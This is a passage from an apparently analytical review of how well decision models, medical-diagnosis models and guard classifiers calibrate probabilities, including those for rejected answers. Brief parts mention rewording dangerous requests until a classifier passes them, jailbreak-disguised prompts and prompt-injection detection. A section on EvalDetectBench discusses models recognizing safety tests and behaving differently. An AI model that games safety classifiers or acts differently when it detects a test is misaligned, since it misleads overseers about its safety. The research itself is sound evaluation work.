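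Some of this success may come from training on the test questions. On a well-known set of English exam questions, Jev scored 94.3% on subjects that need calculation and 91.3% on the others, although TypeSafe lists arithmetic as a weakness and both open models did worse on the calculation subjects. Deußer and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that the questions were in Jev's training data, and they are also cautious about results on other long-established English benchmarks.

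Unlike the first row, the yes/no rows include rejected answers, because they compare the probability of "yes" with how often "yes" was true even when the model answered "no". When each request had many labels, most of them rare, Jev gave "yes" an average probability of 0.209, but "yes" was true only 4.1% of the time. About 85% of these answers concern emotions in online comments, so the result is weak evidence about any one kind of harm. An error in this direction would make a safety classifier too cautious.

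Jev made the opposite error in a test on 116 prompts, some of which contained injections (text written to make a model ignore its instructions). At a threshold of 0.5, it raised no false alarms but missed half of the injections. It ranked the prompts almost perfectly (AUROC 0.982), so a lower threshold would have caught many more.

*JEV versus LLMs* (Denney and DiGiuseppe, 2026) is a second comparison favorable to Jev. It repeated seven published studies in which language models had labeled political texts or rated parties and countries, using human judgments as the reference. Jev was better calibrated than the token probabilities of GPT-6 Luna, an ordinary language model from OpenAI, on all eight tasks compared. When asked which of two parties was further to the right, GPT-6 Luna gave a probability below 0.01 or above 0.99 in 74% of cases. Jev was not consistently better calibrated than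 Qwen3.8-27B, which gave such extreme probabilities in only 16% of cases. Good calibration therefore doesn't seem to require a dedicated decision model.

An operator can also undo good calibration by how they select answers. Zhuang and colleagues used one of their models to judge whether responses were correct. When it judged each response separately, those it gave 80–90% confidence were right 92% of the time. When the researchers generated 32 responses and kept the one with the highest score, accuracy in the same range fell to 78%, because this favors responses that the model overrates. Someone who rewords a dangerous request until a classifier labels it benign would select for errors in much the same way.

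### Jev's confidence value

With each answer to a list question, Jev also returns a number called "confidence". It isn't the probability of the top answer, which is what the word has meant so far. He, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?*, give the documented formula. With K options,

Jev's confidence = (largest probability − 1/K) ÷ (1 − 1/K)

This rescales the probability so that an even split gives 0 and certainty gives 1. It ignores how the remaining probability is divided among the other options. In the sorting example, (0.90, 0.09, 0.01) and (0.90, 0.01, 0.09) both score 0.85, although "dangerous" is nine times as likely in the second list. In their political data, Denney and DiGiuseppe found a correlation of 0.9997 between this value and the probability of the chosen option, and decided not to analyze it separately.

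The top probability that a threshold corresponds to also depends on the number of options. A threshold of 0.9 corresponds to a top probability of 0.95 with two options, 0.933 with three and 0.91 with ten. TypeSafe recommends acting automatically on confident answers and sending the rest to a person or a larger model. An operator who follows this advice treats all errors as equally bad.

The clinical study shows why that can be a problem. It used 2,048 pairs of a patient record and a condition for joining a trial. For each pair, a model had to decide whether the patient met the condition, did not meet it, or had a record with too little information to tell. One of the three datasets also allowed "not applicable". A patient who doesn't meet a condition may be ruled out, while missing information calls for another look at the record. On one dataset, Jev recognized 56.3% of the cases with too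 little information, against 9.9% for the language model Qwen Flash. Jev mislabeled the rest, and a reviewer can't tell from its confidence value whether "too little information" was a close second or had almost no support.

### Questions whose probabilities must agree

One way to test the probabilities a model gives to the options it didn't choose is to ask it several related questions. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested whether such answers are coherent, meaning that they agree with the laws of probability. They used 160 items, each with three possible labels, only one of which applies. In 100 items, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In the other 60, it judges whether passages from a medical paper support the answer "yes", "no", or no clear conclusion.

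For each label, the researchers asked whether it applied, whether it did not apply, and whether one of the other two applied. They also asked one list question, which makes ten questions per item. Write s_a for the probability of "yes" to "the label is a", and n_a for the probability of "yes" to "the label is not a". Then a coherent model must satisfy

s_a + n_a = 1 for each label,

Σ s_a = 1 over the three labels, and

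s_a = R_a, where R_a is the label's probability in the list question.

The table shows how far the answers missed these and two similar requirements, on average and regardless of direction.

| Requirement | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B, first token |
|---|---|---|
| "A" and "not A" add up to 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 |
| "A" and "B or C" add up to 1 | 0.054 | 0.343 |
| "A", "B" and "C" add up to 1 | 0.141 | 0.319 |
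| "B or C" equals "B" plus "C" | 0.138 | 0.158 |
| "A" has the same probability in a yes/no question and in the list | 0.091 | 0.131 |

The first row covers 480 pairs of a statement and its negation. Qwen's figures come from the probability of "yes" as the first token of its reply, and on this measure it rejected both statements in 196 pairs. When it wrote out its probabilities, the average violation fell to 0.122, and it tended to accept both statements. So some of the incoherence comes from how the probability is read rather than from the model's judgment.

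A model that answers near 0 or 1 has little room to violate the first requirement, so confidence alone could make Jev look coherent. The researchers therefore compared pairs where both models gave the original statement a similar probability. The models still differed, at 0.028 for Jev and 0.257 for Qwen.

Jev's answers were still not coherent. Its violation of the first requirement was about five times what random variation between repeated calls would produce. When it judged the three labels separately, their probabilities added up to 1.14 on average, and to more than 1 for 159 of the 160 items. Rescaling them to add up to 1 left their average difference from the probabilities in the list question at about 0.10.

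This matters for an operator who asks directly whether a request is dangerous instead of using the list. If the two question forms give different probabilities for the same event, at least one is wrong by at least half the difference. Li and colleagues conclude that operators should not mix probabilities from different question forms in one decision rule. TypeSafe likewise advises against applying one form's threshold to another, and warns that answers to separate questions need not agree. That warning doesn't fully explain the result, because every question in the test stated that exactly one of the three labels applied.

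### Testing without an answer key

An evaluator can run these checks without an answer key, because the requirements are the same whichever label is right. Of the 480 statements of the form "the label is A", exactly 160 are true, one for each item, so a calibrated model must give them an average probability of 1/3. Jev's average was 0.380, which is 0.047 too high. On average, the probabilities of an item's three labels therefore added up to 0.141 more than 1.

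The test found a calibration error that an evaluation of list questions would have missed, because the probabilities for those questions add up to 1 by design. The test is also cheap, since all of the Jev requests in the study cost less than eight cents. An operator could run the same checks on live requests without paying reviewers to label them.

But a model can pass such a test with probabilities that are uninformative or wrong. Li and colleagues point out that a model would satisfy every requirement if it always gave 1/3 to a single label and 2/3 to its negation, whatever the item. In the earlier example, the system reported (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) when the true shares were (0.90, 0.02, 0.08). It would also pass if it gave 0.02 to "the request is dangerous" and 0.98 to "the request is not dangerous", and answered the other questions to match. Only labeled cases can reveal that it understates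 the probability of danger by a factor of four.

A violation doesn't show which answer is wrong. Some violations may come from sensitivity to wording rather than a failure of logic. Jev's probabilities for "not A" and "B or C", which describe the same event, differed by 0.060 on average. The study didn't test ordinary rewordings, and it compared Jev with only one language model. Larger models may be more coherent.

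### Lists with several correct options

In Munot (2026), in *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, the test was how three decision models divide probability when more than one option is right. It used three datasets:

- MetaTool asks which software tools a request needs.
- HotpotQA asks which passages support the answer to a question.
- ECtHR asks which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights a case violated.

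One question was which tennis player is older, Maria Sharapova or Chanda Rubin. The answer requires both birth dates, which are in separate passages, and the models were told to choose every passage that supports the answer. Jev gave a probability of 0.93 to the passage about Rubin and 0.07 to the one about Sharapova, and the other two models were similarly one-sided.

Munot measured the average gap between the highest and lowest probability given to a correct option. In another experiment, every list consisted of five copies of one correct option, differing only in their random labels. The table shows the gaps in percentage points.

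| List | Dataset | Jev | Liquid d1 | GPT-6 Luna Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several correct options | MetaTool | 74 | 55 | 55 |
| | HotpotQA | 60 | 55 | 57 |
| | ECtHR | 58 | 57 | 61 |
| Five identical copies | MetaTool | 18 | 77 | 79 |
| | HotpotQA | 26 | 69 | 75 |
| | ECtHR | 17 | 37 | 51 |

In 52–85% of the lists with several correct options, the models ranked every correct option above every wrong one. But in 28–50% of those correctly ranked lists, they gave at least one correct option a lower probability than an even split over all the options would.

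An option can therefore get a low probability just because another option is stronger. When Munot removed the correct option with the highest probability, the average probability of the next correct option rose from between 0.11 and 0.19 to between 0.53 and 0.71. A classifier for kinds of harm could behave the same way. If a request involves both weapons and fraud, the classifier might give "weapons" 0.93 and "fraud" 0.07, and an operator who acts on fraud only above 0.25 would miss the fraud.

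Munot also asked a separate yes/no question about each option. The ECE was moderate, at 3 to 9 percentage points, but the error was much larger when probabilities below 0.1 were excluded. These made up 46–78% of all the probabilities, and at least 92% of them concerned wrong options, which are easy to reject.

| Dataset | Probabilities included | Jev | Liquid d1 | GPT-6 Luna Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
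| MetaTool | All | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| | From 0.1 | 9 | 10 | 18 |
| HotpotQA | All | 4 | 8 | 9 |
| | From 0.1 | 12 | 17 | 15 |
| ECtHR | All | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| | From 0.1 | 12 | 8 | 8 |

The increase occurs because ECE averages errors across all the probabilities. If 70% of the probabilities are near zero with an average error of 1 point, and the other 30% have an average error of 12 points, the overall ECE is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 12 = 4.3 points. A safety classifier that answers a separate question about each of many rare harms would have an even larger share of probabilities near zero, so its overall ECE could look even better.

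### If the options must exclude one another

A defender of these models could reply that a list question isn't meant to have several right answers. Its probabilities add up to 1, so two correct options can't both get 0.9. This explains the largest gaps in the first half of the table well, since 0.93 and 0.07 may be reasonable if the question is which single passage best supports the answer. Munot accepts that correct options needn't be equally relevant and that a low share is not by itself a mistake.

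The developers' advice encourages using the probabilities of other options as well as the chosen one. In an example in TypeSafe's documentation, a threshold of 0.25 selects the two correct options out of three, and OpenAI recommends thresholds for filtering and review. In Munot's lists of ten options, even the best thresholds, which were between 0.02 and 0.08, selected exactly the right set in only 34–64% of cases.

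The result for identical copies holds despite this reply. If only one of the five copies counted as right, and it was equally likely to be in any position, the correct probability for each copy would be 0.2. GPT-6 Luna Decisions had an average gap of 79 points on MetaTool, so the copy it rated highest got a probability of at least 0.79 on average. It chose the first copy 98% of the time and would have been right about 20% of the time.

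Lists of exact copies are unusual, though, and position matters less in ordinary lists. Moving the only correct tool from first to tenth place changed accuracy by 2 points for Jev and 4 for Liquid d1, but 13 for GPT-6 Luna Decisions.

Errors also remain on yes/no questions, because each question has its own answer and nothing forces the probabilities to add up to 1. On ECtHR cases with exactly one violated article, the top option had an ECE of 1 to 3 points, while the yes/no questions about individual articles had an ECE of 8 to 12 points after near-zero probabilities were removed. The cases and the form of the question differ, but an evaluator who saw only the first result would expect the probabilities for individual articles to be much better calibrated than they were.

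Some of the yes/no error may come from the wording. The probability of "yes" for Sharapova's passage was at most 0.14 when the yes/no question was whether the passage "supports the answer", but at least 0.52 when it was whether the passage contains information that answers part of the original question.

The reply does not apply at all to another of Munot's tests, which offered only wrong options plus "none of the above", so exactly one option was right. With randomly chosen wrong options, the models picked "none of the above" in 93–100% of cases. On ECtHR, where the wrong options were the articles from the case's own list, they picked it in only 7–37%. Here the top answer itself is wrong, and the same failure would affect a safety classifier given a kind of request its categories don't cover.

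### Questions with known chances

Labeled cases show what happened but not how likely it was. *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it* (Porcedda, 2026) avoids this limitation with Sys1Cal, a set of 92 artificial problems written in 365 versions. Each problem's text determines the exact probability of a statement. Some versions state the probability outright, while others give counts or require several steps of calculation.

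Porcedda asked each question ten times in all three of Jev's forms and compared the average answer with the true probability. The average error was 0.082 for yes/no questions, 0.114 for a ten-level scale from "completely false" to "completely true", and 0.236 for a list containing only "true" and "false". SemIf, an open model tested only on the list, had an error of 0.371. On the list, Jev tended to give "true" a very high probability whenever the true probability was above one half.

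Porcedda suggests that Jev behaves as if it had a third answer, "uncertain", which the list leaves out. In one example, the probabilities are 0.400 for "true", 0.367 for "uncertain" and 0.233 for "false". Removing "uncertain" and rescaling the rest gives

0.400 ÷ (0.400 + 0.233) ≈ 0.632

for "true". If a wrong decision costs 100, the reported 0.632 favors acting as if the statement were true, while 0.400 favors acting as if it were false. Correcting the list answers with this model halved their average error to 0.120. But Porcedda appears to have fitted the correction on the same problems, and a general tendency to exaggerate the likelier answer might produce a similar pattern.

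With two options, one probability determines the other, so Sys1Cal can't test how a model divides the remainder among several alternatives. It does show that good calibration on ordinary questions may not carry over to events like the ones it describes, which are uncertain even to someone with all the facts. Most of the questions Deußer and colleagues used have a definite answer that the model may or may not know. A safety classifier has to handle both kinds of uncertainty, since a short request often doesn't reveal what its author intends.

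The studies also differ on which form is more reliable. Sys1Cal favors yes/no questions, and Tang and Zheng mention a study of simulated populations in which separate yes/no questions, rescaled to add up to 1, were much better calibrated than a list. In the 37-dataset test, the list did better, although the two forms were tested on different datasets. An evaluator should therefore test the exact form the operator will use.

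### Probabilities near zero

For the operator whose worst loss is 1,000, the precaution becomes worthwhile when the probability of danger exceeds about 0.005. Jev reports probabilities to two decimal places, and all 4,320 of its yes/no answers in the coherence study were between 0.01 and 0.99. An operator who took these probabilities literally would calculate an expected loss of at least 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 from answering any request. The precaution means a loss of only 5, so the operator would take it every time, whatever probability Jev reported.

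Answers to list questions can be 0.00, as they were for most of the passages about tennis. If this is ordinary rounding, the unrounded probability could be anywhere from zero to 0.5%, the range in which answering is the better choice. But confirming that the true rate of danger is also that low would again take at least 600 labeled cases from that group.

Liquid d1 reports its probabilities in full, so it can distinguish 0.1% from 0.4%. Those small probabilities may still be inaccurate, and ECE and the Brier score barely change even when one is off by a factor of ten.

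## Tests where a rejected answer can be dangerous

Doctors work with a differential diagnosis, a list of the diseases that could explain a patient's symptoms. They often order a test for an unlikely disease on the list because missing it would do far more harm than missing the others. In some medical benchmarks, language models therefore now give probabilities for several diagnoses. Most AI safety evaluations still use a yes-or-no label and a single confidence value.

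### Four diagnoses and their probabilities

In May 2026, *DDx-TRACE* (2026) tested 13 models that read both text and images on 191 published cases from neuroradiology, the imaging of the brain and nervous system. A model first sees only the patient's history. It can then request scans one at a time, and after each request it lists four diagnoses with probabilities that add up to 1. A judge, Gemini 3 Flash, uses criteria that physicians reviewed to label each diagnosis as exact, acceptable or unmatched. The benchmark then computes

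confidence alignment = P(exact) + P(acceptable) − P(unmatched)

The three probabilities add up to 1, so the probability on unmatched diagnoses is (1 − confidence alignment) ÷ 2. The table shows this probability for the final lists of seven models, next to the average score of their top diagnosis on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Score of top diagnosis | Probability on unmatched diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
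| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.546 | 25% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.541 | 23% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.430 | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.423 | 44% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.302 | 53% |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.168 | 63% |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 0.080 | 82% |

The 13 models put an average of 53% of their probability on diagnoses that the judge rejected. Even the two best models, one of which was the judge itself, put about a quarter of their probability on such diagnoses.

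These figures include the top diagnosis whenever it is unmatched, so they don't isolate the alternatives. They also don't reflect severity. A model gets a perfect score if it gives 0.95 to an acceptable but harmless diagnosis and 0.05 to the deadly disease the patient has.

The score isn't a proper scoring rule either. Suppose a model estimates a 70% chance that one diagnosis is acceptable and a 50% chance that another is. If it splits its probability equally between them, its expected score is 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.3) + 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0.2. If it puts everything on the first diagnosis, its expected score is 0.4, so the score rewards overconfidence.

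The format also gives a model no way to report that the disease may be none of its four candidates. If the model assigns a 30% chance to that possibility, it has to overstate the probability of at least one candidate.

The researchers had four probabilities for every case, but their reliability diagrams and their version of the Brier score use only the highest one. The benchmark is good evidence that models often assign the wrong probabilities, but it doesn't show how often they give a dangerous disease too low a probability.

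*Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) comes closer to measuring confidence in a specific alternative. In one experiment, the researchers chose a wrong diagnosis in advance, inserted evidence for it, and recorded the probability the model then gave it. A hospital could track the probability a model gives to a particular dangerous disease in the same way.

### When the right diagnosis is not on the list

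*Decision and System One Models in Rheumatology* (Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues, 2026) tested decision models alongside ordinary language models that wrote out their probabilities. The tests used 172 questions from Spanish specialist-training exams, in Spanish and English, and 70 patient descriptions, each with 5 to 18 candidate diagnoses. In 18 of the 70 cases, the correct diagnosis was not among the candidates.

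The decision model Jev answered 93.0% of the exam questions correctly in Spanish and 91.9% in English. It gave about three quarters of its answers a probability of at least 0.90, and 98.5% of those were right. Its ECE was 0.030 in Spanish and 0.010 in English. On the 52 patient cases that included the correct diagnosis, its accuracy fell to 50.0% and its ECE rose to 0.174.

The researchers also tested a rule that accepts an answer if its probability is at least 0.90 and otherwise sends the case to a doctor. The last column of the table shows how many answers the rule accepted in the 18 cases where every listed diagnosis was wrong.

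| Model | Correct, of 52 | Accepted, of 52 | Accepted and correct | Accepted, of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, with reasoning | 40 | 23 | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 33 | 22 | 21 | 1 |
| Clef | 31 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Jev | 26 | 13 | 11 | 1 |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 21 | 15 | 11 | 1 |
| Laya | 5 | 13 | 1 | 7 |

The rule accepted at least one wrong diagnosis for six of the nine model setups in the study. For most of those six it accepted only one, so the threshold caught nearly all of these cases. Still, one error in 18 cases is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 27%. GPT-6 Sol had no accepted errors among the 52 ordinary cases but had one among these 18.

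The probabilities cover only the listed options, so an option can get a high probability just because the others fit even worse. Adding "None of the above" helped less than one might expect. GPT-6 Luna chose it in 4 of the 18 cases where it was correct, Microsoft-Decision-1 in 3, and GPT-6 Sol and Jev in none. Laya chose it in 9, but also in 32 of the 52 cases where a listed diagnosis was correct. This agrees with Munot's finding that decision models often fail to choose this option when the wrong answers are plausible.

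One exam question shows how a rejected answer can be dangerous. The test-taker must choose which diagnosis to rule out first, and with what test, for a 70-year-old man with worsening back pain and a mild fever. Microsoft-Decision-1 answered incorrectly in Spanish, giving a probability of 0.969 to a noninflammatory stiffening of the spine. That left at most 0.031 for the other three options, which included a spinal infection and cancer that had spread to the bone. It answered the same question correctly in English.

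Madrid-García and colleagues collected probabilities for every option, but they too measured calibration only for the selected one. Their results show how well the 0.90 rule works, but not whether a doctor could rely on the 0.031.

### Severe conditions and small samples

A system could be well calibrated overall and poorly calibrated for the most serious diseases. In *Aletheia*, Walusimbi, Oguti and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small language model on 27,000 examples covering 50 conditions to build a diagnostic assistant for clinics in Uganda that runs offline on a laptop. Its overall ECE was 0.275, and calibration was worst for conditions they classed as critical.

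This is weak evidence because the test had only ten cases, one per condition, and they came from the same templates as most of the training data. The system put the right diagnosis first in eight cases and among its top three in all ten. If the ECE comes from the same ten cases, chance could explain most of it. A perfectly calibrated system with two answers in each of the five bins between 0.5 and 1 would have an expected ECE of about 0.23. Splitting ten cases into four levels of severity leaves only two or three per level.

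Walusimbi and colleagues responded sensibly to the result. Their interface shows the diagnoses in order, with a bar for relative likelihood and a label for severity, and doesn't present the probability as its main signal. A clinician can then see that a critical disease is on the list without relying on an inaccurate number.

Nazzal (2026), in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, tested GPT-4.1 nano on 45 invented patients, each described in three prompt formats. The model had to choose between two diagnoses, an Alzheimer-type disorder and cognitive problems caused by depression. It was underconfident overall, with 93.5% accuracy and 78.4% average confidence in the 108 trials that had a correct answer. But it was overconfident when the evidence moderately favored Alzheimer's and some of it conflicted, with 44.4% accuracy and 72.8% confidence.

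Nazzal's results by condition show that all seven errors were Alzheimer-type cases that the model attributed to depression. The model was therefore right in all 47 trials where it reported "Alzheimer-type" and in 54 of the 61 (89%) where it reported "depression". Separating the results by reported answer shows the direction of the errors but still hides the group with 44.4% accuracy, because correct answers on easier cases outnumber those errors. That group had only nine trials, from three patients, so it needs a larger test. A hospital would still want to know about it, since conflicting evidence is common in real patients.

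### Guard models that choose between safe and unsafe

A guard model is a classifier that checks users' messages to a chatbot, or the chatbot's replies, and blocks content that breaks the rules. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran the first broad test of guard models' calibration in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, with 9 models on 12 public benchmarks. They used the token probabilities of two labels, such as "safe" and "unsafe", and scored only the probability of the label the model chose.

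Most of the models were overconfident. The lowest average ECE was 0.144 for users' prompts and 0.114 for chatbots' responses, and several models gave most of their answers a confidence above 0.9. On prompts disguised to get around safety rules, the most accurate guard, WildGuard, still classified well but had an ECE of 0.349.

Many guards also output a type of harm after "unsafe". Liu and colleagues left these types out because different guards use different lists, and they argued that the first yes-or-no decision matters most. Later studies have taken a similar approach. For example, *UniGuard* (October 2026) converted other guards' labels to "safe" and "unsafe" before measuring calibration.

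When a test has only two labels, "safe" and "unsafe", the confidence in the chosen label also gives the probability of the other. Calibrating only the chosen answer is therefore enough if the evaluator checks "safe" and "unsafe" answers separately and the operator treats all unsafe content alike. An operator who considers weapon instructions much worse than an insult needs more than these two labels.

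*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) shows why the first condition matters. Hu combined seven safety benchmarks, taking about 200 items from each, half of them harmful. Models chose whether to flag each item, and Hu measured calibration using the token probability of the chosen option. We can calculate how often each answer was right from the error rates Hu published for the five ranked models.

| Model | ECE | "Flag" correct | "Do not flag" correct |
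|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.127 | 82% | 63% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.168 | 77% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.195 | 83% | 76% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.197 | 69% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.368 | 52% | 66% |

OLMo has the lowest ECE, but it misses 54% of the harmful items, and 37% of the items it doesn't flag are harmful. An operator who chose a model by ECE would pick the one that lets the most harm through. Hu also concludes that ECE alone can't rank moderators.

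Hu also splits the ECE by the true label. For Llama-3.1-8B, which flags nearly everything, the ECE is 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on benign ones. This split helps show the direction of errors, but it doesn't measure calibration. If a perfectly calibrated guard calls 100 items safe with confidence 0.9, it is right on 90 and wrong on 10. Splitting by true label still produces a gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.1 on the safe items and 0.9 on the unsafe ones. The same objection applies to some of the 2024 results. The highest ECE there, 0.681, came from a guard tested on a set of harmful requests, where every "safe" answer is wrong by construction.

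Temperature scaling reduced the ECE of the general-purpose models in Hu's test by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. It changed none of their decisions, so OLMo would still miss 54% of the harmful items despite its much better calibration score.

### From a balanced test to real traffic

Half the items in Hu's test are harmful, which gives both kinds of error equal weight, but harmful requests are usually much rarer in real use. If they made up 1% of requests and both models kept their error rates, about 0.6% of the requests OLMo left unflagged would be harmful, compared with 0.1% for Gemma. For the operator whose worst loss is 1,000, the break-even point is 0.5%, so the choice of model could change the decision. OLMo's "flag" answers, which are right 82% of the time in the test, would be right only about 5% of the time. Confidence calibrated on the benchmark would therefore be far too high for these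 answers in real use.

Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, built a guard whose output an operator can adjust for this difference. The model hides parts of a text and tries to reconstruct them, once assuming the text is safe and once assuming it is unsafe. The ratio of the two likelihoods measures how strongly the text supports one label over the other. The researchers convert this ratio to a probability by assuming that the two labels are equally common. Under that assumption, the guard had an ECE of 0.0875, compared with 0.1384 for the widely used Qwen3Guard.

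An operator who knows how common unsafe requests are can replace the assumption:

odds of unsafe in real use = reported odds × (share unsafe ÷ share safe)

A reported probability of 90% means odds of 9 to 1. If 1% of requests are unsafe, the adjusted odds are 9 × 1/99, or about 0.09, which is a probability of 8%. The operator's break-even point of 0.5% corresponds to a reported probability of about 33%. The adjustment works only if the ratio is accurate and unsafe requests in real use resemble those in the test. That resemblance is doubtful when users adapt to the guard.

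Some guards produce almost no intermediate probabilities to adjust. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares a guard that outputs only a label with one that reasons in writing first. The label-only guard's harm probabilities had an ECE of 0.043, which temperature scaling reduced to 0.015. For the reasoning guard, 99.8% of the scores were at 0 or 1, and it kept only about a tenth of its ability to detect harm when it was allowed to wrongly block just 1% of harmless content. Even if the labels are usually right, an operator can't use scores like these to separate a 0.1% risk from a 1% risk.

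A few systems already use more than the top answer. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a classifier for prompts in Bangla, gives a probability to each of several risk labels and applies two rules. It refuses if "unsafe" has a probability of at least 0.43, and otherwise sends the prompt for review if the top label has a probability of 0.55 or less. The first rule can refuse a prompt even when "unsafe" isn't the top answer, so the probability of a rejected answer affects the decision. The thresholds are still high for a serious harm. A prompt with 0.56 for "safe" and 0.42 for "unsafe" is neither refused nor sent for review. *BanglaVeilGuard* sets its thresholds to balance missed harms against false alarms on 348 examples, not to reflect how serious each error is. It also keeps a stricter setting, with a threshold of 0.35, for operators who want to catch more harmful prompts.

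### Grades of severity and hazardous knowledge

Evaluators often collect detailed judgments and reduce them to yes or no. One benchmark in Hu's test has human toxicity ratings from 1 to 5. Hu counts 4 and 5 as harmful and 1 and 2 as benign, and leaves out items rated 3. Another benchmark has 14 categories of harm, and any of them is a reason to flag. Yes-or-no labels make the benchmarks comparable, but two posts with a 10% probability of "flag" look identical even if one would be a 4 at worst and the other a 5. Leaving out items rated 3 also removes many of the cases where a moderator most needs a good probability.

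A grader that returned a probability for each grade would avoid this. The operator could assign a loss to each grade and calculate the expected loss, as in the earlier examples, and the evaluator could check the probability of the worst grade separately. The yes-or-no version is sufficient only if all grades above the cutoff have about the same loss.

In multiple-choice tests of hazardous knowledge, a correct answer indicates danger because it shows that the model knows something it could misuse. WMDP, a 2024 benchmark on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, has four options per question, and evaluators normally report only accuracy. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.34 and a wrong one 0.36. It gets no credit, just like a model that gives the correct option 0.02. If this happened on many questions, low accuracy would conceal substantial knowledge. The top answer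 isn't enough to detect that knowledge, even if its confidence is calibrated. The average probability of the correct option would be more informative, and an evaluator who can read token probabilities can compute it without extra calls to the model.

### Judging whether a transcript is a test

A model that recognizes a safety test may behave differently than it would in real use, which makes the result less reliable. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measure how well models can tell the two apart. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and had 12 models judge them. After each transcript, the judge answers up to five questions, such as whether the interaction serves a practical task or measures the model's performance. Each answer counts as either "evaluation" or "real use", and

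P(eval) = answers that indicate an evaluation ÷ questions asked

The researchers choose the questions for each judge separately. They test every set of up to five questions from a pool of 20 (21,699 sets) on a fifth of the transcripts and keep the set that best separates tests from real use.

P(eval) is a share of votes. The judge never states a probability, and with five questions the result can only be a multiple of 0.2. The questions also measure different things. On two sets of work tasks, GPT-5.4's answers indicated an evaluation at most 5% of the time when the question was about the motive for the interaction, but more than 89% of the time when it was about the interaction's origin. An average near 0.5 can therefore come from two confident answers that conflict.

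The benchmark scores P(eval) by AUROC, which here measures how well P(eval) separates tests from real use. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues chose AUROC because asking whether a transcript is a test may make a judge more inclined to say that it is, and AUROC doesn't change if this raises all the values equally.

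This is a reasonable choice for comparing models, but it leaves calibration untested, and other results suggest that P(eval) is too high. Its average was about 0.5 in an experiment with transcripts of real use only, and above 0.83 for three leading models on a selection of benchmarks. If the two figures are comparable, P(eval) would average about 0.67 on an equal mix of tests and real use, but a calibrated average would be 0.5. Which model wrote the transcript explained 11% of the variation in P(eval) for real use, and every judge found transcripts from Claude Opus 4.5 the most realistic.

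The yes-or-no format leaves no third answer hidden, but an evaluator would need to turn P(eval) into a real probability before using it to decide how far to trust a safety test. The evaluator could ask the judge for a probability and then check it separately for the transcripts that the judge attributes to real use. Those transcripts matter most because mistaking a recognizable test for real use would make a safety result look more reliable than it is.

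### What developers report

Developers publish little that would help here. In their review, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the reports on nine recent models, including DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, GPT-OSS and OLMo 3. They describe the review as an illustration and accept that they may have missed isolated cases. It also doesn't cover the newest models, such as GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, so it can't show whether their developers have started publishing calibration results.

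Research on guard models has gone further. In 2024, Liu and colleagues called for developers to measure the calibration of every new guard they release, and several of the 2026 papers report it. But these papers give a single ECE, for either the chosen label or the probability of harm, without separate results for each answer.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense propose that every leaderboard add a column for calibration and that reviewers treat its absence as a flaw in the method. They also point out that a model that acts on its own, for example by running commands on a computer, sometimes takes an action that it gives a very low probability, and that standard calibration scores don't detect this. A column showing confidence in the chosen answer would be an improvement, but it wouldn't cover these rare actions.

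### The case for the simple check

The strongest argument for checking only the top answer is that nearly everyone can do it now with the benchmarks they already use. It produces a single number that readers can compare across models, whether a question has two options or eighteen. If the standard were more demanding, developers might continue to publish no calibration results.

Calibrating only the chosen answer is also enough when the choice is just to accept an answer or pass it to a person, and all errors are about equally harmful. Jev's 0.90 threshold worked well on the rheumatology exam, and in Hu's test, removing the least confident answers lowered every model's error rate. Checking only the chosen diagnosis also revealed Jev's overconfidence on the patient cases.

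Some models can't yet reliably report more than their confidence in the chosen answer. Madrid-García and colleagues asked the ordinary language models for a probability for every diagnosis. In 164 of Qwen3-8B's 210 replies and 120 of Gemma 4 12B's, the probabilities didn't add up to 1. This objection is becoming weaker, since GPT-6 Sol with reasoning made no such mistakes. For current leading models, the only drawback of a complete list is a slightly longer reply.

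### What a fuller report would contain

For each answer the system gives, a report for safety decisions should first list the probability of each severe outcome and how often that outcome occurred. The table shows an example for the sorting system, with invented results for 7,000 requests.

| Reported answer | Requests | Average confidence | Correct | Average stated probability of "dangerous" | Actually dangerous (95% interval) |
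|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 6,000 | 97% | 97% | 0.2% | 0.6% (0.4–0.8%) |
| Ambiguous | 700 | 70% | 70% | 8% | 9% (7–11%) |
| Dangerous | 300 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% (75–84%) |

The simple check finds no error because confidence matches accuracy in every row, but the first row contains a serious error. An operator who relied on the stated 0.2% would expect a loss of about 2 from answering a request that the system calls benign, and so would answer it. The real expected loss is about 6, more than the loss of 5 from taking the precaution. The report needs to include the number of requests because with 600 benign requests instead of 6,000, the evaluator would expect to find about four dangerous ones, which is compatible with any rate from 0.2% to 1.7%.

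The report should also state what share of the test cases were dangerous, so that an operator can adjust the figures to real traffic. And it should give results for kinds of case likely to be difficult, such as patients with conflicting symptoms or requests in a less common language. Nazzal's pilot suggests that separating the results by answer alone won't reveal these difficult kinds.

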